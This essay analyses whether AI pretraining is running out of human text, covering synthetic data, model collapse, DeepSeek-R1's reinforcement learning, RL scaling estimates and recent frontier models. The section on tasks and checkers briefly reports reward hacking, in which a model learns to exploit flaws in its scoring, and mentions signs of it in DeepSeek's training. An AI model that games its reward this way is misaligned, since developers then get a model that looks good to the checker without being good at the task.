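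Developers also keep collecting new human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies that case and derives how much weight training should give to the new real data. Above a threshold weight, collapse does not occur. The paper also cites work in which performance fell once the amount of synthetic data passed a critical level, so adding more synthetic data can do harm even when developers keep adding new human text.

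Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports that successive learners trained on each other's output can settle on a stable, structured dataset. It also acknowledges that the theory still needs extending to nonlinear networks, which include all practical language models. A stable structure might also preserve the rules of grammar better than it preserves isolated facts, such as the date of a minor battle, which don't follow from any rule.

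Work in 2026 has paid more attention to which cases disappear. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little text, and communities that appear rarely in the data, will be harmed sooner and more severely than others. The table of rare sentences shows why, since a sentence that appears once is far more likely to be lost than one that appears ten times. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to estimate, from measurements of a single generation, the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of the group's true share within a given number of generations. This is more useful to a developer than a proof about infinitely many generations, because a model can become bad at a rare language long before it forgets the language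 entirely.

### Synthetic text in large pretraining runs

Developers have put trillions of synthetic tokens into pretraining. *BeyondWeb* describes a "data wall" that the field hit when collections reached trillions of tokens and further information-dense text became very scarce. It lists xAI and the team behind the Kimi models among the organizations spending heavily on rewritten text, and notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5. *BeyondWeb* comes from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for others and so has a commercial interest in both the claim of a data wall and the proposed remedy. The paper's own experiments covered models of up to 8 billion parameters.

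The clearest public figures come from one of DatologyAI's customers. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project:

- about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text
- about 1 trillion tokens in languages other than English, made by similar methods
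- about 0.8 trillion tokens of computer code

If all of this went into the mix, about 40% of Trinity Large's training data was synthetic, or some 7 trillion tokens. The other 10 trillion is less than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 two years earlier, so Trinity Large probably trained on less human text than Llama 3, even though it trained on more tokens in total.

Rewriting text takes little compute compared with training. If a model with 10 billion parameters reads 8 trillion tokens and writes 8 trillion, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it uses 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute-optimal training run on 17 trillion tokens takes about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rewriting adds less than 1%. A developer with more compute than text can therefore use the extra compute to produce more training text, at least up to a point.

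How long synthetic data could delay a shortage depends on how much a rewritten page is worth compared with a new one. If 7 trillion synthetic tokens were as good as new human text, adding them to 10 trillion would multiply the supply by 1.7. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, this would delay a shortage by about seven months. Ten rewrites of every page, each worth as much as a new page, would delay it by 2.7 years. Both figures are overestimates, because a rewrite repeats the facts of its source and a model gains less from each repetition. The gain from rewriting also overlaps with the gain from repeated passes over the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues had already counted.

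Measuring how much synthetic text helped a model requires two training runs with the same compute, one with rewritten pages and one that repeats the original pages. The benefit can't be determined from the amount of synthetic text in the training data or the model's final quality. Few developers will pay for the second run at the scale of Trinity Large.

Developers can also get synthetic text from stronger models built by others, as the South Korean company SKT did for its model A.X K2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a total of 8.2 trillion tokens, including web text, code, books and synthetic data. SKT produced its new synthetic data with "stronger open-source models" as well as its own, so part of what A.X K2 learned came indirectly from the training data of other developers' models. The leading laboratories have no stronger model to use in this way. SKT also substantially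 increased the proportion of records of models using tools, and in the later stages of pretraining it mixed in examples of instructions with answers, which developers used to save for post-training.

Google has said less about amounts. In December 2025 Matt Turck, an investor who hosts a technology podcast, interviewed Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3 and a co-author of the 2022 paper on compute-optimal training, which helped establish how much text a model needs. In the notes to The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), Turck describes a shift from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one, in which choosing and measuring data matter as much as volume. The notes also mention the "rise (and risks) of synthetic data loops", and the segment on the subject is headed "Synthetic data: powerful, dangerous". This account gives some support to reading (a), since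 Borgeaud leads pretraining work at a laboratory with as much access to data as any.

### Whether this is still pretraining

A developer that pretrains a model on partly rewritten text may or may not still be doing pretraining "as we know it".

The case that the old practice has ended starts with Sutskever's list of successors, which includes synthetic data. For most of the GPT era, developers trained bigger models on more human-written text, usually in a single pass. A company that fills 40% of a training run with model-written text has abandoned that practice, for roughly the reason Sutskever gave. The mixture now also includes instruction examples and records of tool use, which differ greatly from crawled web text.

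Pretraining arguably continues because the training program still reads trillions of tokens, adjusts the model to predict the next one, and produces a base model that needs post-training. Rewriting a page depends on the human original, so it is closely related to filtering and rereading. Few people would say that filtering ended pretraining, even when developers began to discard 85% of a crawl.

The second case is stronger for the synthetic text that developers have described in most detail. Rewriting gets more out of the same internet, and developers pay for it because they expect large pretraining runs to keep improving their models, which counts against reading (c). It also leaves the limit on human text in place, which is consistent with reading (a). Sutskever was right that the narrower practice of training each new model on more new web text would end, at least for developers such as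 Arcee.

This answer could change if most of a training set consisted of proofs, programs and completed tasks that models had generated and software had verified. The model might still be trained to predict the next token, but the information would no longer come mainly from people's writing, and the size of the internet would do little to limit such training. The tool-use records in A.X K2's training data may be a step in that direction, but SKT lists them alongside the web text, code and books that the model still trains on.

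## Reasoning, reinforcement learning and agents

Sutskever's list of successors to pretraining also included inference-time compute and agents. Reinforcement learning (RL), which he did not list, made both practical. In RL the model generates its own training data, so it needs very little new human text. But RL requires tasks whose results a program can check, and a great deal of compute, because each score carries very little information.

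### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek made a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

Each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning in text before giving a result. Software then scored the 512 answers, comparing mathematics results with the known solutions and running code against a set of tests. The score gave equal weight to correctness and to separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format.

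The adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other attempts at the same question. For attempt i with score r_i, DeepSeek's algorithm computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these values. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

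Over 10,400 of these steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of reasoning, but as training went on its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly. Accuracy and answer length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

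R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek added several stages, including training on about 800,000 example answers, mostly written by its own models. These stages made the model much better at following instructions but hardly better at mathematics, with R1 scoring 79.8% on the same contest.

### Buying accuracy with longer answers

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so a 10,000-token answer takes about a hundred times as much compute as a 100-token answer. The extra tokens let the model break a problem into small steps and go back when one fails.

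In *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimated from charts OpenAI published with o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the model's score on AIME, a math contest, from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. He found nearly the same rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the contest and for several OpenAI models on a set of abstract puzzles, though some models level off sooner on some tests. A developer can also use the compute to generate several answers at once. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common result, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

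Reinforcement learning let models benefit from much longer answers. Ord compared Sonnet 3.7 with its probable base model, which did only slightly worse when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long, which the base model could not have used productively. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a new training method that did not take much more training compute.

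This suits a developer in the position Sutskever described, with growing compute and a fixed stock of text. However, a laboratory can spread the one-time cost of pretraining over all its users, while it pays for a long answer every time someone asks a question.

### Tasks and checkers instead of documents

DeepSeek had about 146,000 questions for RL, including 26,000 in mathematics. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each and totaled about 3.2 million tokens, or one for every 4.7 million tokens of pretraining text. Near the end of R1-Zero's training, an answer was about 9,000 tokens long, so 16 attempts at one 122-token question produced about 144,000 tokens to train on. The question could also be reused, because the model's answers changed as it learned.

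RL still depends on pretraining. DeepSeek noted that its pretraining text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible answers for RL to select from.

The new shortage is of reliable ways to score answers. In mathematics, DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and used only problems whose answer is a number, an expression or an equation. No rule can score an essay, so for general requests it used reward models, which are neural networks trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one is better. Training against these models can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. DeepSeek saw signs of this when it trained against reward models for longer, and used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of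 its final RL stage. It described extending pure RL to tasks without a dependable score as an open challenge.

Even tasks with a clear right answer need preparation. Programming contest websites do not publish the tests they use to judge solutions, so for 7,655 contest problems DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generated tests. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught incorrect solutions. DeepSeek did little RL on larger software projects because checking the results took too long, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's earlier model built from the same base.

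Developers train an agent in an environment, which combines a task, the tools the agent may use and a way to score the result. About 8,000 of DeepSeek's problems were simple environments, each with a bug report from a real project, the faulty code, and tests that the repaired code had to pass. Environments for office work or scientific research are harder to build because success is harder to define.

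Several developers and analysts expected this to become a constraint. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a "massive data collection effort" to extend the company's checkable training data from mathematics and code to many more domains. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) warned that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough varied problems. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, call data a "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

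A shortage of reinforcement learning environments is easier to relieve than a shortage of text. Paying people to write pretraining text is prohibitively expensive, but a model can attempt a well-made task many times, and a developer can commission more tasks in whatever subject it needs. Spending more doesn't help in subjects where nobody knows how to write a good scoring rule.

### One bit per attempt

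A model gets a correction at every token during pretraining, but in RL on pass/fail tasks it gets one score after writing thousands of tokens. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) quantifies this difference.

GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 distinct tokens, so an untrained model gains at most about 16 bits of information from seeing the next one. A model that has learned only how common each token is gains about 11 bits, and a well-trained model, which can largely predict the next token from context, gains about 3. Ord checked the last figure against GPT-4's rumoured size of a trillion parameters, which hold about 3 × 10^13 bits. Dividing that by his assumed 10^13 tokens of training text also gives 3 bits per token.

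If a fraction p of attempts succeed, a pass/fail score carries

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the attempts succeed. It falls to 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred does, because the model then usually learns only that it has failed again.

| Training signal | Tokens | Information available (bits) | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
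| Pretraining, late in the run | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Pass/fail task, half the attempts succeed | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Pass/fail task, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.000008 |
| Long agent task, half the attempts succeed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each was scored only as pass or fail, the correctness scores contained at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the pretraining text contained about 44 trillion bits. Yet RL raised the AIME score by 62 points, so the number of bits must be a poor guide to how useful they are.

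Ord had anticipated part of this objection. He pointed out that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a developer could give credit for partial success. He also pointed out that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use.

In July 2026 the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* developed that last point into an explanation. RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives it a correction at every token, yet works less well than RL. The post argues that most corrections in pretraining concern incidental wording and outweigh the few that affect whether a task succeeds. A pass/fail score provides little information, but all of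 it concerns the goal. The post describes itself as speculative and reports no experiments of its own, but its explanation fits the R1-Zero result better than a simple count of bits does.

The same post concedes that so few bits can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it. RL could therefore not teach a model English. An RL system that learns Atari games from scratch needs enormous amounts of play because it has to learn everything from the scores, including how to make sense of the screen. Language models can skip that stage because they have already learned so much from text.

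For harder tasks, developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from examples of the behaviour they will later reward. This raises the share of attempts that succeed, so that RL has successes to reinforce. Developers of agents need records of long tasks carried out with tools, and ordinary web pages contain few of them. SKT's decision to put more tool-use records into the pretraining mix for A.X K2 makes sense for that reason.

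### How much compute moved to reinforcement learning

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI quoted him in its study of reasoning models and estimated that RL for R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, and generated about 2 trillion tokens.

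Epoch AI's estimate is probably too high. R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer for 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the other 2,200, so it cannot have generated more than about 0.21 trillion tokens. Generating that many tokens and training on them would take about 2% of the compute used for pretraining. The estimate could still be right for R1 itself if its RL stages were much longer than R1-Zero's. Epoch AI found smaller shares for two other reasoning models, under 1% for one from Nvidia and under 0.01% for one from Microsoft, but both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by other companies' models.

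RL's share of training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI said that it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier, and Epoch AI interpreted this as referring to RL compute. Epoch calculated that, at that pace, RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

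xAI seems to have reached that point first. In July 2025 xAI said it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL on Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier RL run. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Ord read a chart from the launch video as showing equal amounts for the two stages. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million in all, so an equal split would put the RL bill near $245 million, only six months after Amodei's remark about $1 million.

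Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached an equal split of compute between pretraining and RL but were probably close. A month later, in the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that companies now used more compute for RL than for pretraining, citing what people were saying on Twitter. He may well have been right, but the laboratories that could confirm it do not publish the split.

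A shift of this size reduces the demand for text. Under the compute-optimal rule, putting half of a fixed amount of compute into RL reduces the text needed to 71% of what it would have been, and putting in nine tenths reduces it to 32%. With training sets otherwise growing 2.4-fold a year, the first change would delay a shortage by about five months and the second by about sixteen. Demand would then grow as fast as before, unless the RL share kept rising.

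### Whether reinforcement learning can keep scaling

The charts Ord used to study inference-time compute also show the effect of more RL compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 33% to about 66%, half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as he expected if ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the inference-time compute.

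To compare RL with pretraining, he used two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since each tenfold increase in inference compute corresponds to a hundredfold increase in RL compute, an improvement the size of one GPT generation would take a million times the RL compute.

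The early gains added little to total training compute because RL started so small. In Ord's example, o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and ten times more RL raised this to only 1.1 times. Once RL and pretraining are equal, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. A millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would use five years of the world's electricity. In October Ord expected one more tenfold jump at a tolerable price. By November, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), he allowed for "another jump or two".

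The step from inference to pretraining is the shakiest part of this argument because it multiplies rough ratios from different tests, then extrapolates across six orders of magnitude. Ord had linked the poor returns to the small amount of information in each score, but replies in the forum thread *How well does RL scale* questioned that explanation too. A commenter whom he addresses as Jacob pointed out that if RL were 10,000 times less efficient at every scale, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope would be shallower only if the inefficiency got worse as training went on.

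Ord agreed, and suggested that longer answers might account for part of it. R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. RL would then need the square of the increase in compute that pretraining needs, or 10,000 times where pretraining needs 100. Ord's headline figure is the cube of pretraining's increase. Jacob guessed that the true exponent lies between 1.5 and 2, which means 1,000 to 10,000 times. He also expected better training tasks to help, since developers had so far found it cheaper to add compute than to add good tasks.

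Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (February 2026), accepts that RL helps largely by making long answers productive, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. It objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's axes. This objection is weak, because Ord's November version reproduces a copy with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. Its other evidence is stronger. In one study, a better RL method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek had used, although at far smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget.

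Research on how reinforcement learning scales with compute is young. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the field had no predictive method for RL comparable to the scaling laws for pretraining. After more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they fitted S-shaped curves, in which the gains from more compute eventually level off. Extending a straight line from the middle of such a curve gives little indication of where it will level off.

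The other disagreement is about cost. Ord calculated that consumers who now pay about $1 a day would face bills near $1,000 a day if each GPT-sized improvement took 1,000 times the inference-time compute. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. At Epoch AI's rate, falling costs would offset a 1,000-fold increase in three to four years. That is quick by most standards but still longer than the two years between GPT generations, so Ord and Epoch AI can both be right.

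Another comment in the thread argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference-time compute stops helping, so it can make a model able to solve tasks that the older model would fail however long it worked. Ord mostly agreed, but stressed that users would still have to pay for the longer answers. A further comment estimated that training runs would exhaust natural text at between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, while RL could continue to use more compute. Developers might then put most of their compute into RL even if it scales badly, because pretraining would no longer be a better use of it.

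### Agents and METR's time horizons

Agents need long chains of correct steps, so they were a harder test of RL than contest mathematics. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tracks agents' progress with a "time horizon". METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

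METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower bound and cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. The model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean it can replace a person for two working days.

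Ord's argument implies that RL should struggle most in training agents. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, including everything it read, for tasks that took people an hour and a half. Ord guessed that a model might write a million of those tokens before it learned whether it had succeeded. Time horizons kept lengthening after he wrote, growing at least threefold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which counts against any simple prediction that RL would provide too few bits of information and soon halt progress.

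Ord's own prediction was narrower. He expected RL to keep deepening the abilities that developers train for, but expected models to lose breadth, with fewer of the unplanned skills that GPT-3 and GPT-4 picked up from the web. Sutskever made a similar complaint in 2025. METR's results cannot settle this, because most of its tasks involve software, where developers have the best checkers and have concentrated their training. The results also cannot show how much of the improvement came from RL, since successive models may also differ in their pretraining.

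## What happened to pretraining in 2025 and 2026

A new model may improve on its predecessor because of better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both, and outsiders can rarely tell which. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how much compute or how many tokens they use to train their leading models, so most figures are outside estimates, ranging from careful to close to guesswork. Even so, three releases in 2025 bear directly on reading (c), the claim that pretraining would stop being a main source of progress.

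### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, eleven weeks after Sutskever's talk. It was the company's largest model yet, and it answers without first producing a chain of reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the model's gains to more compute and data, along with improvements in architecture and optimization.

The announcement gives no figure for compute or data. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, came closest to giving one on the day of the release. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, quotes him as saying that the model "lies at that next order of magnitude", counting compute and efficiency improvements together. The engineers who trained the model discussed the same convention in a conversation OpenAI recorded in April. Lockwood's transcript, *GPT 4.5*, includes their remark that each whole number in the GPT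 series stands for a hundredfold increase, which makes a half step tenfold.

An outside estimate in the online post *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts pretraining compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for two Chinese models and 100 to 200 times as much for GPT-4.5, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size would train on 32 to 45 trillion tokens, two or three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The highest estimate of the usable text in Common Crawl is 52 trillion tokens.

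The table compares OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4.5 with those for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
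| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and answered far more factual questions correctly than either GPT-4o or o3-mini. In mathematics it got four times as many answers right as GPT-4o, but fewer than half as many as o3-mini. Someone interested mainly in mathematics and code could reasonably have concluded that RL was the better investment.

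The comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it spent on pretraining GPT-4o and also scaled up GPT-4.5's post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes new techniques for training large models with data derived from smaller ones, which must account for some of the gain.

Users noticed a smaller difference than the test scores suggest. In OpenAI's published comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Chen gave Kantrowitz slightly higher numbers, 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was charging developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering them the model long term.

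Kantrowitz asked Chen whether the returns from adding compute and data had begun to shrink. "No, we are seeing the same returns", he answered. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed diminishing returns among the reasons the industry was looking for other approaches. Both can be right, because Chen was reporting that the latest tenfold scale-up had delivered what the scaling law predicted, and that law implies a shrinking gain per dollar.

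OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its "last non-chain-of-thought model", meaning that later models would reason step by step before answering. Fortune described GPT-4.5 as the last model OpenAI would build with its old pretraining method of ever bigger models and ever more data. OpenAI's statement does not imply this, because a reasoning model starts from a pretrained model, which can be as large as the developer chooses.

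### Whether data or compute held OpenAI back

The April recording is the best public evidence of what limited a leading laboratory's pretraining. According to the transcribed passages, one team member said that up to roughly GPT-4 they had been "largely just in a compute-constrained environment", so their research had focused on that constraint. Starting with GPT-4.5, the team member said, they were "much more data bound" "for some aspects of the data". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the same recording, contains a blunter sentence: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

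These remarks support reading (b), that developers had reached the limit by 2024, more directly than anything else OpenAI has published. Work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before its release, so the team had run into the limit before Sutskever described it. However, the team described a shortage of only some kinds of data and did not say which. That fits the distinction between running out of good text in particular subjects and running out of text altogether.

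Compute was also still a problem. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the GPT-4.5 run needed more compute than any single cluster could supply, so the company had to train across several. For the next tenfold increase, he wanted hardware and software that could tolerate faults without engineers having to keep the run going. GPT-4.5 was also said to have taken hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". These remarks are much closer to Sutskever's 2023 explanation, in which the need for new data centers determined the pace.

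The team's answer to the data shortage was better algorithms. One member said that language models make "spectacular" use of data, but that "there's a ceiling to how deep of an insight" they can gain from it, and that people learn from far less. For decades the field had worked on getting more out of each unit of compute. Now it would be "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there". If the need for text grows 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, developers would have to find six or seven 15% improvements in data efficiency every year to keep up. That is a lot, but the effort had hardly begun, and the speaker thought it "a little foolish" to predict a wall.

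They also discussed how far ordinary pretraining could go with the methods of the day, and Deciphr AI's notes give the answer as something like a GPT-5.5. Under the team's naming convention that would mean a hundred times the compute of GPT-4.5. Starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, within the range of the outside estimate, a compute-optimal run of that size would read about 400 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the central estimate for the whole effective stock of public text. The engineers' guess and the data-stock forecast therefore put the limit in nearly the same place. (OpenAI has since released a model under the name GPT-5.5, but nothing indicates that it used that much compute.)

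### GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of roughly hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between GPT generations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have meant about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

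Epoch AI's explanation is that until the autumn of 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new RL methods then made it possible to gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. The final training run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

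The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5, which could have produced a better model than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a very large model takes longer, uses more compute for every experiment, and requires high-quality tasks that take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which from OpenAI's perspective was "a big disaster".

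The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. Over that period, the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would have allowed a 56-fold increase. Some companies trained much larger models, but these were not clearly better than competitors' best models. Epoch AI's example is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

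Reading (c) therefore describes OpenAI's flagship in 2025 quite well. The company improved its best model while probably spending less on training it, and most of the improvement seems to have come from post-training. But a shortage of text plays almost no part in Epoch AI's explanation, which is that OpenAI moved its effort because a new method was cheap and still had easy gains left. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, had said much the same in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview in which he called 2025 "the year of reasoning" and denied that there was a wall.

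GPT-5 is weaker evidence of pretraining's decline than it looks, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI asks whether a large model's compute should count toward the total of a smaller model trained on its output. If GPT-4.5 helped to train GPT-5, OpenAI's large pretraining run was still contributing to its newer model. Second, final training runs use only part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

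Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be brief. RL compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute, and after that it could keep growing only if total training compute grew too. Epoch AI therefore predicted that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good pretraining data or RL environments might prevent this.

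OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without publishing a compute figure, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Even a much larger total would not show that pretraining had recovered, because the increase could have gone into RL, as Epoch AI allowed.

### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Vinyals, Sutskever's co-author on the 2014 paper and now one of the leaders of Gemini, attributed its success to better pretraining and better post-training in a post on X, which the blogger Kellogg reproduces. His comments on pretraining contradicted "the popular belief that scaling is over", which he linked to the NeurIPS talk with Sutskever and Le. He called the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 "as big as we've ever seen" and wrote that there were "No walls in sight!"

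A year earlier Vinyals had said that making models bigger was no longer enough. He did not quite reverse that view in the post, because he credited an improvement in pretraining without saying that Google had achieved it with a bigger model or more text.

A few weeks later Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini 3, gave the podcast interview that Turck summarized as a shift from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one. This is compatible with what Vinyals said, though the two statements conflict if taken as slogans. Borgeaud was describing the supply of tokens, which is D in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Vinyals was describing the abilities that come with a lower loss, L, and L can fall while D stays the same.

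The formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which reads 13 trillion tokens, and increase its compute tenfold. The part of the loss above the floor then changes as follows:

| Use of ten times the compute | Fall in the loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| Larger model and more text, in compute-optimal proportion | 29% |
| Larger model, same text | 19% |
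| Larger model, same text, each token worth twice as much | 31% |

In the last case, the developer has improved its data or training method so that the model learns as much from 13 trillion tokens as it did from 26 trillion before. This developer gets slightly more from the extra compute than one with unlimited text and the old method. The constants come from much smaller runs, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a laboratory short of text can still record its largest gain if it uses its text better.

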